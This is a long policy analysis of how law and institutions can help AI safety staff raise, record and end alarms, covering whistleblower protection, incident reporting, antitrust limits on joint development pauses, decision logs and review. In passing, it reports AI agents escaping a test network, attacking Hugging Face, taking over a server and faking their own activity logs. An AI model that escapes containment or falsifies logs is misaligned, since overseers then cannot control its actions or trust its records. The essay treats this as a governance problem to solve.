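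Report volumes fit the model. American banks and similar institutions filed about 81,000 reports in 1997 and about 567,000 in 2006. Financial firms of all kinds filed 4.6 million in 2023. Part of the growth came from extending the duty to other businesses and from software that flags more transactions, so the totals can't show how much of it was defensive. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, police or other investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the banks' reports. That figure probably understates how much investigators use the reports, because banks would like to file fewer of them and investigators can search old ones without contacting the bank.

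Italian officials expected inflated risk estimates after the L'Aquila convictions. These would cause the same problem, because a mayor could no longer tell a serious warning from one issued to avoid blame.

Charging employees a fee to report their own company would be a terrible idea. But the people receiving reports could ask a company to state its evidence and estimate the chance of real danger. This would take the company some effort and let the recipients read the most serious reports first. Companies would give honest estimates only if they were not fined for a low estimate that turned out to be wrong.

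### What SB 53 gives an AI whistleblower

California law strongly protects some employees of frontier developers. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the AI law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

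If the employee sues, he must show that his report probably contributed to his punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have punished him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up. The company can't suspend that order by appealing.

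Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a warning, though three months is a long time in an emergency.

The law protects people who make honest, reasonable mistakes. A researcher who reports a dangerous result can keep his protection even if a later test shows that the first was faulty. An employee may use the internal channel if he believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers him only if he has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with only a hunch can therefore report it anonymously and still lack this protection if his manager works out who he is.

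Early warnings are often hunches. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had signs of suspicious activity in a research network and a plausible explanation for it. An employee who distrusted that explanation would have struggled to show a specific danger large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the law. It might have been better to allege that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, since that is illegal however small the danger.

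The law also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on making models faster and notices that one has escaped is not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects him if he reports a violation, but a serious danger may not violate any law. The listed recipients do not include outside evaluators or other companies, so this part of the law would not have protected an OpenAI employee who called Hugging Face.

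SB 53 would do little to protect the engineer with the unsafe hacking test, even if it covered him. His company could argue that it dismissed him for leaving the test connected, which may well be a legitimate, independent reason. SB 53 protects people who report their employer's conduct, but NASA's system also protects people who report their own conduct.

In November 2026 a panel appointed by California's governor recommended extending the whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Contractors often do the testing, and a company can decline to renew their contracts. Former employees have less reason to fear for their jobs, but a company may still threaten to sue them or withhold their shares. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could have lost vested shares for criticising the company. The EU's whistleblower directive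 already covers contractors and former workers, and likewise protects people who make a mistaken report if they had reasonable grounds to think it was true. It applies to breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so it too leaves out many dangers that break no law.

The panel also proposed that state officials assign evaluators to companies, instead of letting companies hire them. This may help evaluators more than any right to sue, because an evaluator the company cannot replace has less to fear from giving it bad news.

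### Companies that report themselves

A developer that reports an incident gets much less protection. SB 53 keeps the report out of public records but does not stop the state from using it against the developer. The law excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, whether it overstated the danger or understated it. This does not protect the developer from a lawsuit over the incident itself.

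A company that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million. The rules resemble the bank system without its immunity. So far, the narrow definition of an incident has probably prevented a flood of reports. The governor's panel would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. A company with two days to decide whether an event counts will tend to report it, so the state would need enough staff to read the reports. The fine is too small to make a large developer report everything, but legislators could recreate the banks' problem of over-reporting if they raised it sharply.

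California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week that the panel reported, seeking to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The lawsuit concerns the attacks and not the disclosure, and victims need some remedy, but other companies' lawyers will notice that OpenAI was sued after it came forward. A safe harbor could bar the state from using a company's report as evidence if the company filed it promptly, while still letting the state sue on evidence it finds elsewhere.

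Evaluators may soon have a duty to report as well. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would protect whistleblowers and require outside evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours about certain kinds of "imminent" risk. A duty helps evaluators who fear offending a client, because they can say the law required them to report. But if Congress added heavy penalties for silence and none for careless reports, evaluators would have reason to call almost any risk imminent.

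### Why a joint pause may be illegal

A developer that pauses alone in response to a warning falls behind its rivals. If it arranges for them to pause too, it may break antitrust law.

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk joined his call the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight describes his proposal as three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually a global arrangement. The first step does not require competitors to agree. The second might, for example, require a model that can break into software at a certain rate to pass agreed safety checks before anyone develops it further. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and might need government mediation or antitrust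 waivers.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction of output. If a court decided that the agreement's only purpose was to restrict output, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

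The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would have to show that their case is different, perhaps by showing that a short pause was a necessary part of joint safety testing.

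Holland & Knight contrasts two ways companies could word an agreement. They could promise to slow down together, or they could promise to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. Courts would view the research agreement much more favorably, but it might not produce a pause.

Private plaintiffs can sue under the antitrust laws and recover three times their losses. Suppose a company loses 10 units from a needless pause if it pauses alone, 3 if its rivals join in, and 50 if it misses a real danger. It would pause alone once the chance of danger reached 17%, and jointly at 6%. But a 5% chance of losing a 200-unit lawsuit over a needless joint pause adds an expected loss of 10 units to the 3, which would make pausing jointly worse for the company than pausing alone and raise the joint threshold to 21%.

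### What existing law covers

Competitors already have considerable freedom to share technical warnings. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a policy statement on cybersecurity. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and the agencies consider properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities of their models or their release dates.

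The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with federal agencies. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the public can't obtain this information, and regulators can't use it against the companies. Companies that use designated government channels are also protected from lawsuits over the sharing. These protections are close to the safe harbor that AI incident reports lack, but a model that deceives its developer may not count as a cyber threat under the law.

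The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers what Holland & Knight calls partial protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the companies notify the government. Congress wrote the act to cover joint research, so it is an awkward fit for agreements to do less research.

If OpenAI had understood the attack sooner, existing law would probably have let it warn Anthropic and Google about how its agents escaped. An agreement among the three companies to stop similar training for a month would have been much riskier legally.

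### The proposed exemption

Two versions of an exemption for joint delays appeared in Congress in the summer of 2026. Representative Bob Latta's version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would let companies exchange information to coordinate delays or limits on AI training, testing or release. Companies would first have to send the attorney general and the FTC written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they could begin a pause quickly because they would not have to wait for approval.

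The amendment covers risks such as weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control and AI that improves itself dangerously. A company sued over a pause would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for safety, although an insubstantial part of the activity could serve other purposes. An honest false alarm could still qualify because the test concerns the company's purpose, not the outcome.

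The companies lose their immunity if the attorney general or the FTC determines that they are not acting in good faith or are unreasonably harming competition. This condition guards against abuse, but it also means that a company might lose its immunity after a change of administration and has to plan for that before agreeing to pause.

On 23 July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It refers expressly to companies that "enter into agreements" to delay AI, whereas Latta's amendment refers to exchanging information or assistance. A court might therefore read the amendment as protecting companies when they discuss a delay but not when they agree to one. Latta introduced a bill with the same title in the House that day, and U.S. Congress records list nine sponsors from both parties.

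*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and does not list joint delays among the key provisions. Senator Schiff's office (2026) does mention them. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument about blame, because the exemption would make inaction harder to defend as well as making action safer.

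An antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats seems easier to pass than one for pauses. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

### Safety measure or protection from competition

Antitrust officials are mostly unconvinced that AI needs an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

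Their predecessors from the other party largely agreed. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's post, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe and that the law doesn't prohibit genuine safety collaboration.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In October 2025, well before the dispute over joint pauses, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig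 (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes AI companies as seeking a broad one.

The suspicion is reasonable, but how strong it is depends on which companies the pause binds. If the three leading developers stop for six weeks and nobody else does, smaller rivals catch up, so such a pause is a poor way for the leaders to protect their position. They would gain more from a long pause that saved them the expense of competing with each other, or from rules that kept smaller companies from reaching their level. An exemption could therefore cover only short pauses, require a new notice for each extension, and forbid participants from pressuring companies outside the agreement.

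Supporters answer that companies can't solve the problem separately. Just Security published an argument that each developer skimps on safeguards because it fears falling behind, and that a firm legal basis for collaboration would help. Kanter's point holds for ordinary product safety, where a company can usually fix its product alone. It is weaker if the danger comes from how fast companies are racing each other.

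A government order would avoid much of the dispute, because companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) preferred advance regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

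The agencies have an opportunity to provide that guidance because they were already revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). But guidance only describes what the agencies intend to enforce. Courts may find it persuasive, but state governments and private plaintiffs can still sue, as the analysis on Mondaq notes.

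Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. During COVID-19, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A week may be too long once a model has escaped. Developers could instead submit an agreement in advance to each pause a certain kind of training for two weeks if an independent evaluator confirmed a specified danger. The department would then have time to object before an emergency, and a safety chief who wanted to pause would not first have to persuade the company's lawyers.

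## Recording the reasons at the time

A safety chief who can lawfully pause a training run may still have to explain, a year later, why he paused it or let it continue. By then everyone knows how things turned out, and he may misremember his reasoning. A decision record he wrote before he knew the outcome gives an inquiry better evidence than his memory.

### What to write down

A useful record answers seven questions:

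- When did he decide, and when did he write the entry?
- What evidence did he have, and what did he know to be missing?
- How likely did he think the danger was?
- Which options did he reject, and why?
- Who disagreed?
- What new evidence would change the decision?
- When will someone review it?

In an invented example, a duty officer suspends a hacking test because he thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has reached the internet.

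| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Decided 14:20, written 14:26 |
| Evidence | An agent tried three times to contact an address outside the permitted list. The network filter blocked two attempts. Nobody yet knows whether the third succeeded. |
| Probability of danger | 10% |
| Decision | Suspend this test for up to 24 hours. Expected loss: one day's delay for one team. |
| Options rejected | Closer monitoring, because it would not stop an agent that is already outside. Suspending all tests, because nothing suggests that the others are affected. |
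| Dissent | The network engineer puts the chance at 2% and blames a badly configured tool. |
| What would change the decision | Resume if the logs show that the third attempt failed. Stop all tests and call the head of security if they show a connection. |
| Next review | 18:00, by the head of security |

The decision-maker should give the probability as a number. "A real possibility" can mean 5% to one reader and 50% to another, and the decision-maker could later claim to have meant either.

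An officer who lets the test run should have to fill in the same form. He would record the same evidence and the same 10% probability, but he would have to explain why he rejected a one-day suspension. He would struggle to do so convincingly, because with the invented losses used earlier, a suspension is far better than doing nothing at that probability. If the company required an entry only from people who act, waiting would mean less paperwork and leave less evidence.

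People often let things continue without noticing that they have made a decision, so the company needs a rule that any alert above a certain level requires an entry. The workload should be manageable. The single indicator in the earlier example went off 670 times in 10,000 cases, so at 15 minutes per entry, staff would need about 168 hours to write all the entries.

### The logs that British emergency services keep

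British police, fire and ambulance commanders who respond to an incident together keep a joint log of their decisions. The template in JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016), from the program that helps the three services work together, takes them through six steps:

1. What has happened, what do we know, and what might happen next?
2. What are the risks, and do I need to act immediately or find out more?
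3. Which policies and procedures have I taken into account?
4. What options are open to me?
5. What have we decided, why, and what do we think will happen?
6. When did we review the decision, and with what result?

Each commander with an entry in the log signs it. The log also names who made each decision and who wrote it down. A separate note-taker would also help an AI company, because the duty officer could keep working on the incident.

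Most of the guidance in JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022) is about making the log hard to alter. Commanders should write in ink or keep the log electronically, enter information at the first reasonable opportunity, and explain any delay of more than a few minutes. They should correct a mistake by putting a single line through it and initialing it, never by erasing it. They should also draw lines through blank space so that nobody can add anything later.

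The template has no field for a probability or for dissent. It includes a question about whether the commanders share an understanding of the situation and the conclusions, which may encourage a commander with doubts to sign anyway. The guidance is also to note facts and not interpretations of them. This is sensible for a conversation with a witness, but an estimate of a 10% chance of danger is an interpretation, and the decision depends on it. A log for AI incidents should have separate fields for facts and interpretations.

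An AI company's software can serve the same purpose as ink in a paper log by adding the time to each entry automatically and accepting corrections only as new entries. The company's models must not be able to edit the log. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs.

JESIP offers practical advice, and it cites no evidence that commanders who keep good logs make better decisions or receive less blame.

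### How a record changes later blame

A record may protect an official from blame after a false alarm but expose him to it after a missed warning. The entry shows that the duty officer had a good reason to suspend the test, even if nothing was wrong. But if he lets the test run and the agent does serious damage, the entry also shows that he knew about the third attempt.

He gets the first benefit only if reviewers believe him. The official in the earlier example expects 4 units of blame for a false alarm and 6 for a missed warning. Suppose that reviewers who accept his record forgive a false alarm completely, and that those who don't accept it blame him as before. If c is the chance that they accept it, his threshold becomes:

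t = 4(1 − c) / (4(1 − c) + 6)

Without a record, the decision-maker acts once the chance of danger reaches 40%. If he keeps a record and thinks reviewers are as likely as not to accept it, he acts at 25%. To act at 10%, he must be at least 83% sure that they will accept it, or at least 75% sure if the record also raises his blame for ignoring a real danger from 6 units to 9.

A careful record can protect a decision to wait just as well as a decision to pause. If a thorough record makes reviewers equally forgiving of both errors, the threshold stays at 40%, as it does when an immunity halves both kinds of blame. Reviewers therefore need to check whether the decision followed from the officer's estimate, which they can do only if the record includes a number. If a pause is worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger, an officer who writes 10% and does nothing has made a mistake, however well he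 documents it.

An AI company and its regulator also need to agree on the standard before anything goes wrong. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that American intelligence agencies get blamed for both false alarms and missed warnings. They want the political parties to agree on open measures of accuracy, because otherwise the agencies respond to each round of blame with symbolic changes. The company and regulator could likewise agree in advance on the probability that justifies each response.

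Reviewers may pay more attention to reasons if they have to give reasons themselves. In *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, Silva and Simões asked 251 people to judge someone else's ethically dubious decision. People usually find such decisions more acceptable when the consequences are good. Participants who had to answer for how they reached their judgment were harsher than the rest, though only for some consequences. This is indirect evidence about records, because the experiment varied what the judges had to answer for, and an honest mistake about a danger differs from dubious ethics. A direct test would describe the same missed warning to two groups of mock jurors and show only one group the official's log.

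### Objecting in writing

British ministers can overrule a senior official's objection to spending money, but they have to do it in writing. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends public money. According to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*, the process works like this:

1. The accounting officer checks a significant proposal against the Treasury's standards.
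2. If it falls short, he raises the problem with the minister to see whether they can solve it.
3. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official asks for a formal written direction to do so.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the department then has to tell the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, which informs the Public Accounts Committee. The committee can investigate.

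Blame for wasting the money moves from the official to the minister. Civil Service World reports that officials want the document to protect them when a parliamentary committee questions them. The minister gets what he wanted, but he can't later claim that his officials recommended it.

Ministerial directions were rare before the pandemic. The Institute for Government once counted 55 since 1990, most of them over value for money, and a former head of the civil service called them the "nuclear option". Ministers issued seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. In June 2020 alone, the department published six from the business secretary, Alok Sharma, who overrode civil servants' concerns about whether business support schemes would give value for money.

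The officials may have been right that they could not show the schemes were good value, and Sharma may have been right that businesses could not wait for proof. The direction let him get the money out quickly without making the officials certify something they doubted. This is useful in an emergency because officials who fear blame no longer have to block a decision to protect themselves. The Institute for Government warns that more directions do not always mean more bad policies, though each direction may get less scrutiny when there are so many.

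An AI company could use the same procedure to make warnings harder to ignore. If the safety chief wants to pause a training run and the chief executive refuses, the safety chief could ask for a written direction to continue. This is similar to an override, but it requires only a person's objection rather than a trigger, so it also covers dangers that nobody thought to list.

Asking for a written order may annoy the boss, and a safety chief is probably easier to dismiss than a senior civil servant. Suppose a written order would cut the safety chief's blame for a missed warning from 6 units to 1, but asking for one would do 2 units of harm to his career. He gains from asking only if the chance of danger is above 2/5, or 40%. If the company asked for objections at every review, and asking for a written order did him only 0.1 units of harm, he would gain from objecting whenever the chance was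 above 2%. But a chief executive who signs such orders every week may stop reading them.

### Judging people by their reasons or their results

A record lets reviewers hold people accountable for how they reached a decision, not only for its outcome. An officer who ignores a 10% chance of danger will avoid harm nine times in ten, so a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would usually praise him. Early experiments also favoured judging people by how they decided, but later findings are more mixed.

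In one of the best-known early experiments, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) asked participants to estimate other people's attitudes. Some expected to be interviewed about how they had made their judgments, and others expected to be assessed on their accuracy. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014) that those accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities. When a well-calibrated person calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared holding people accountable for outcomes to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which tells him what to do but not how.

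Patil and colleagues see two weaknesses in this kind of experiment. Participants usually did not know what the evaluator considered a good process, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. Employees generally do know what their organisation expects, and may just conform to it. The experiments may also have treated process groups with more respect, since an interviewer wanted to hear how they thought, while some outcome groups only received a bonus for good answers.

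Accountability in general has mixed effects. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when it reduces bias, makes no difference, or makes bias worse. They also asked whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say they think, which is a concern with any written record. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said it helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

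An officer should write down his estimate before he hears what his boss thinks and, if he has time, before he decides. The entry for the next review should start from the current evidence, and he should not have to defend the earlier entry.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which accountability for process consistently led to better judgments on fairly simple tasks. The advantage did not carry over to complex tasks, in which people have to interpret several signs together. Judging a warning about an AI system is often a complex task, since an odd network request may mean little by itself but suggest a serious problem if a password has also been stolen.

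The largest of these experiments tested forecasts of real events. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence to be scored in one of three ways. Over ten months, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities and written reasons, and could update both at any time.

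Everyone had the same training. The researchers scored the outcome group on accuracy alone. They based half of the process group's score on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other trained forecasters found its written reasons. They scored a hybrid group on accuracy and process, weighted equally. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who always answers 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

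| Basis of the group's scores | Brier score of its averaged forecasts (lower is better) | Share of times that reading its reasons led someone to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the tournament. For individual forecasters, the difference was much smaller and was not statistically significant on one of the two accuracy measures. The process group's written reasons were the most persuasive. When readers updated their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the reasons.

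A separate group with no accountability scored 0.411, much worse than the 0.282 of a comparable group judged on outcomes. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to the unaccountable group in the same random way. That group also had no training or feedback. The lack of training probably does not explain its worse score, since untrained forecasters judged on outcomes did as well as trained ones.

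Chang and colleagues' result seriously challenges the view that officials should answer only for their reasoning. But their forecasters learned the answers to about three questions a month, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold with less feedback. An official who makes one shutdown decision in his career can't learn from outcomes this way, and an inquiry that judged him on that one result would mostly measure luck. Duty officers who handle minor alerts every week are more like the forecasters, so a company could judge them on both their reasons and their accuracy.

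The company would need to choose its measure of accuracy carefully. Suppose the true chance of danger is 10%. An officer who writes 10% has an average Brier score of 0.18. One who exaggerates and writes 40% scores 0.36, which is clearly worse, but one who plays the danger down to 1% scores 0.196, which is barely worse. A simple count would reveal the understatement more easily. If he has written 1% on 100 entries and ten of the dangers prove real, he has been understating the risk.

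### Why records fail

An officer who expects an inquiry may write down the reasons that sound best instead of the ones he acted on. Patil and colleagues describe the worry that process accountability can become a ritual, in which employees follow the accepted procedure and then use it to excuse poor results. A company can make this harder by requiring each entry to include the strongest evidence against the decision. The wording of the form may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast telling people to "justify" their views with asking them to help others understand why they see things as they do. The second sounds less accusatory and may produce more honest answers.

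Writing can also delay action, so an officer should be able to order a reversible step first and write the entry within, say, 15 minutes. Before a shutdown, he should usually write down his estimate first, because a shutdown is harder to undo and getting the decision right is more likely to matter than a few minutes' delay. An entry written two days later is much weaker evidence, since he may know the outcome by then.

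People's real doubts may appear only in private messages. If a chat program deletes messages after a week, an inquiry may find a log that records no doubts and never see the conversation in which three engineers worried about the test. The company's systems should automatically preserve the messages of everyone involved as soon as a serious alert arrives, so that preservation doesn't depend on anyone remembering or choosing to do it. If good-faith immunity depends on an official having written down his reasons, legislators could also make him lose it for destroying messages that contradict them.

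Fear of disclosure can stop people from writing anything down. An entry that put the chance of an escape at 10% would help a plaintiff's case, so a company's lawyers may advise staff to discuss such risks by telephone. An engineer who wrote down a doubt then becomes the easiest person to blame, while a colleague who had the same doubt and kept quiet appears not to have known. The company can reduce this unfairness by requiring an entry from everyone who took part and treating a missing entry as a more serious fault than a wrong estimate. A law could also stop plaintiffs from using an estimate as an admission of fault, while still letting them use the facts in the entry.

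### When to publish

Immediate publication gives outsiders a chance to object while the decision can still change. Since 2011, the presumption in Britain has been that the government will publish ministerial directions, and the transport department immediately published one in February 2015. But publication can defeat the purpose of a decision. If a minister rescues a struggling company against official advice, the news may lead its creditors to demand their money at once. An AI company that immediately published how an agent had escaped might help other people's agents escape.

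Delayed publication avoids this problem but lets the people responsible choose a convenient moment. The Institute for Government found that some directions stayed unpublished for many months. By then a minister may have moved to another job, and the public may have lost interest. A company should therefore set the publication date when it writes the record, and should need an outsider's agreement to postpone it.

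When a direction has to stay secret, the accounting officer still shares it with the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the relevant departmental committee, explaining why it is secret and when he expects to publish it, according to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The public isn't told even how many confidential directions there are. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish such information (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

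An AI company could combine these approaches by sending each serious entry to a regulator within an hour, publishing a running count of entries, and publishing the text after 90 days with dangerous technical details removed. If the company doesn't trust the regulator with the text, it could instead send a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry. Anyone who later sees the full text can recompute the code to check that nobody has changed the text. But the regulator couldn't judge the decision until the company released the text.

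### Safety cases

Some AI researchers want developers to write a much longer document, called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used them for years. For example, a developer might claim that its agents cannot reach the internet during a test, divide this into smaller claims about the network and the software, and give evidence for each.

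A developer can write a safety case before training a model as well as before releasing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. An early safety case is more speculative because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But the developer would have to state what it expects the model to be able to do and which safeguards it is relying on before it has spent heavily on training and has a strong reason to finish.

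Existing frameworks don't always cover this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models, but only in some cases to models the company uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

A safety case leaves out much of what investigators would want to know. A developer writes it to argue that a system is safe enough, so it has little reason to include an employee's dissent or the cheaper precautions it rejected. The document need not contain a probability of disaster. It also describes what the developer believed at the time of writing, and can become outdated as soon as a test goes wrong. After the agents took over an internal server in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to reconsider any claim that its test environment was isolated.

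The developer could link the two documents by numbering the claims in the safety case and having duty staff note in the log which claim each alert puts in doubt. In the model entry, the third attempt to reach an outside address would count against the claim that agents cannot reach the internet. If the safety case depended on that claim, permission to run the test could lapse until someone showed that the attempt had failed or signed a new argument for continuing.

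## Ending an alarm and judging it afterwards

Triggers, committees, immunity and written reasons can make it easier for an official to raise an alarm, but they don't make the official end it, and they could also protect someone who raises alarms carelessly. Five controls can limit these risks: an expiry date, a new vote to continue, a duty to use the least restrictive measure, independent review, and loss of protection for officials who act in bad faith.

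### Expiry and renewal

California's governor must end a state of emergency as soon as conditions allow, but no law requires him to check by a set date. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that governors often ended emergencies in batches. Governor Brown ended 103 on one day in May 2011, and Governor Newsom ended 61 on one day in December 2019, all inherited from earlier governors. Dozens of emergencies are unlikely to have finished on the same day. The legislature could have ended any of them earlier by a vote of both houses. The power to end an alarm may therefore achieve little if nothing prompts anyone to use it.

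Blame gives officials a reason to keep alarms going too long. Suppose an extra week of a shutdown does society 5 units of harm if there is no danger, and ending it too soon does 50 if the danger is real. Continuing is worthwhile only while the chance of danger is above about 9%. But an official might expect 6 units of blame for ending the shutdown too soon and only 0.1 for a needless extra week. He would then continue until the chance fell below about 2%. If the shutdown lapsed unless he signed a renewal, people could trace a needless week to him. If that raised his expected blame for the extra week to 0.6 units, he would end the shutdown once the chance of danger fell below about 9%.

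Many governments already set expiry dates for emergencies. In 36 American states, an emergency lapses unless the governor or legislature renews it within a set period, from 15 days to six months depending on the state. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

An official who renews his own alarm may do so out of habit, so someone else should eventually have to agree. The Legislative Analyst's Office recommends that California limit emergencies in two stages. After a few months, the governor would have to explain why the emergency should continue and what would end it, and any order he did not list as necessary would lapse. After a year or more, his emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature extended them. An AI company could use a shorter timetable. A duty officer could pause a test for 24 hours, a committee could extend the pause by two weeks,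 and any further extension would need the board's approval.

A short time limit can end an alarm while the danger continues. *Considerations for State Legislation Addressing Emergency and Disaster Authorities*, from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, argues that a first declaration should last at least 30 days because responding to floods and wildfires takes time. It warns that a gap before the legislature grants an extension can delay the response and lead to deaths. If too few committee members turn up to renew an AI pause, the rules could extend it once, by 72 hours, while the company finds substitutes.

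Officials can also get around an expiry date by declaring the same emergency again. A model law on public health emergencies would make a governor wait at least 15 days before doing so. Requiring new evidence would be safer, because the danger could return during the wait.

### The least restrictive measure

An official should choose the least disruptive step that protects the public about as well as the alternatives. Critics can nearly always think of a less disruptive one in hindsight, so reviewers should consider only steps that the official knew of and had time to try. A workable rule is that officials must explain in the decision record why the next less disruptive step would not be enough. Under this rule, the officials who ordered the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models would have had to explain why they did not start with a narrower fix.

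Overseers also need a way to remove one restriction and keep the rest. California's legislature can end an entire emergency but has no formal way to cancel a single order. If lawmakers had thought the COVID-19 stay-at-home order lasted too long, they could have stopped it only by ending the whole emergency, which might have cost the state a lot of federal money. New York's legislature can end a single order. With that power, a body overseeing an AI shutdown could restore ordinary customers' access while keeping the model's hacking abilities blocked.

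### Reviewing every alarm and every override

A company that reviews only the decisions that end badly will miss most of the reckless ones, because a manager who overrides a trigger at a 10% chance of danger usually causes no harm. Reviewers should therefore examine every override and every alarm, including those that proved correct, because an official can be right by luck.

The reviewers should not work for anyone who took part. Ideally, they would also judge the decision before learning how it turned out. They could read the decision record with the outcome removed and write down what they would have done. This works better for minor incidents than for famous ones, whose outcomes the reviewers will already know.

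A reviewer could read each short entry but fully investigate only the overrides, the shutdowns and a random 5% of minor alarms. In the earlier example with 670 alarms, the random sample would be about 34 minor cases.

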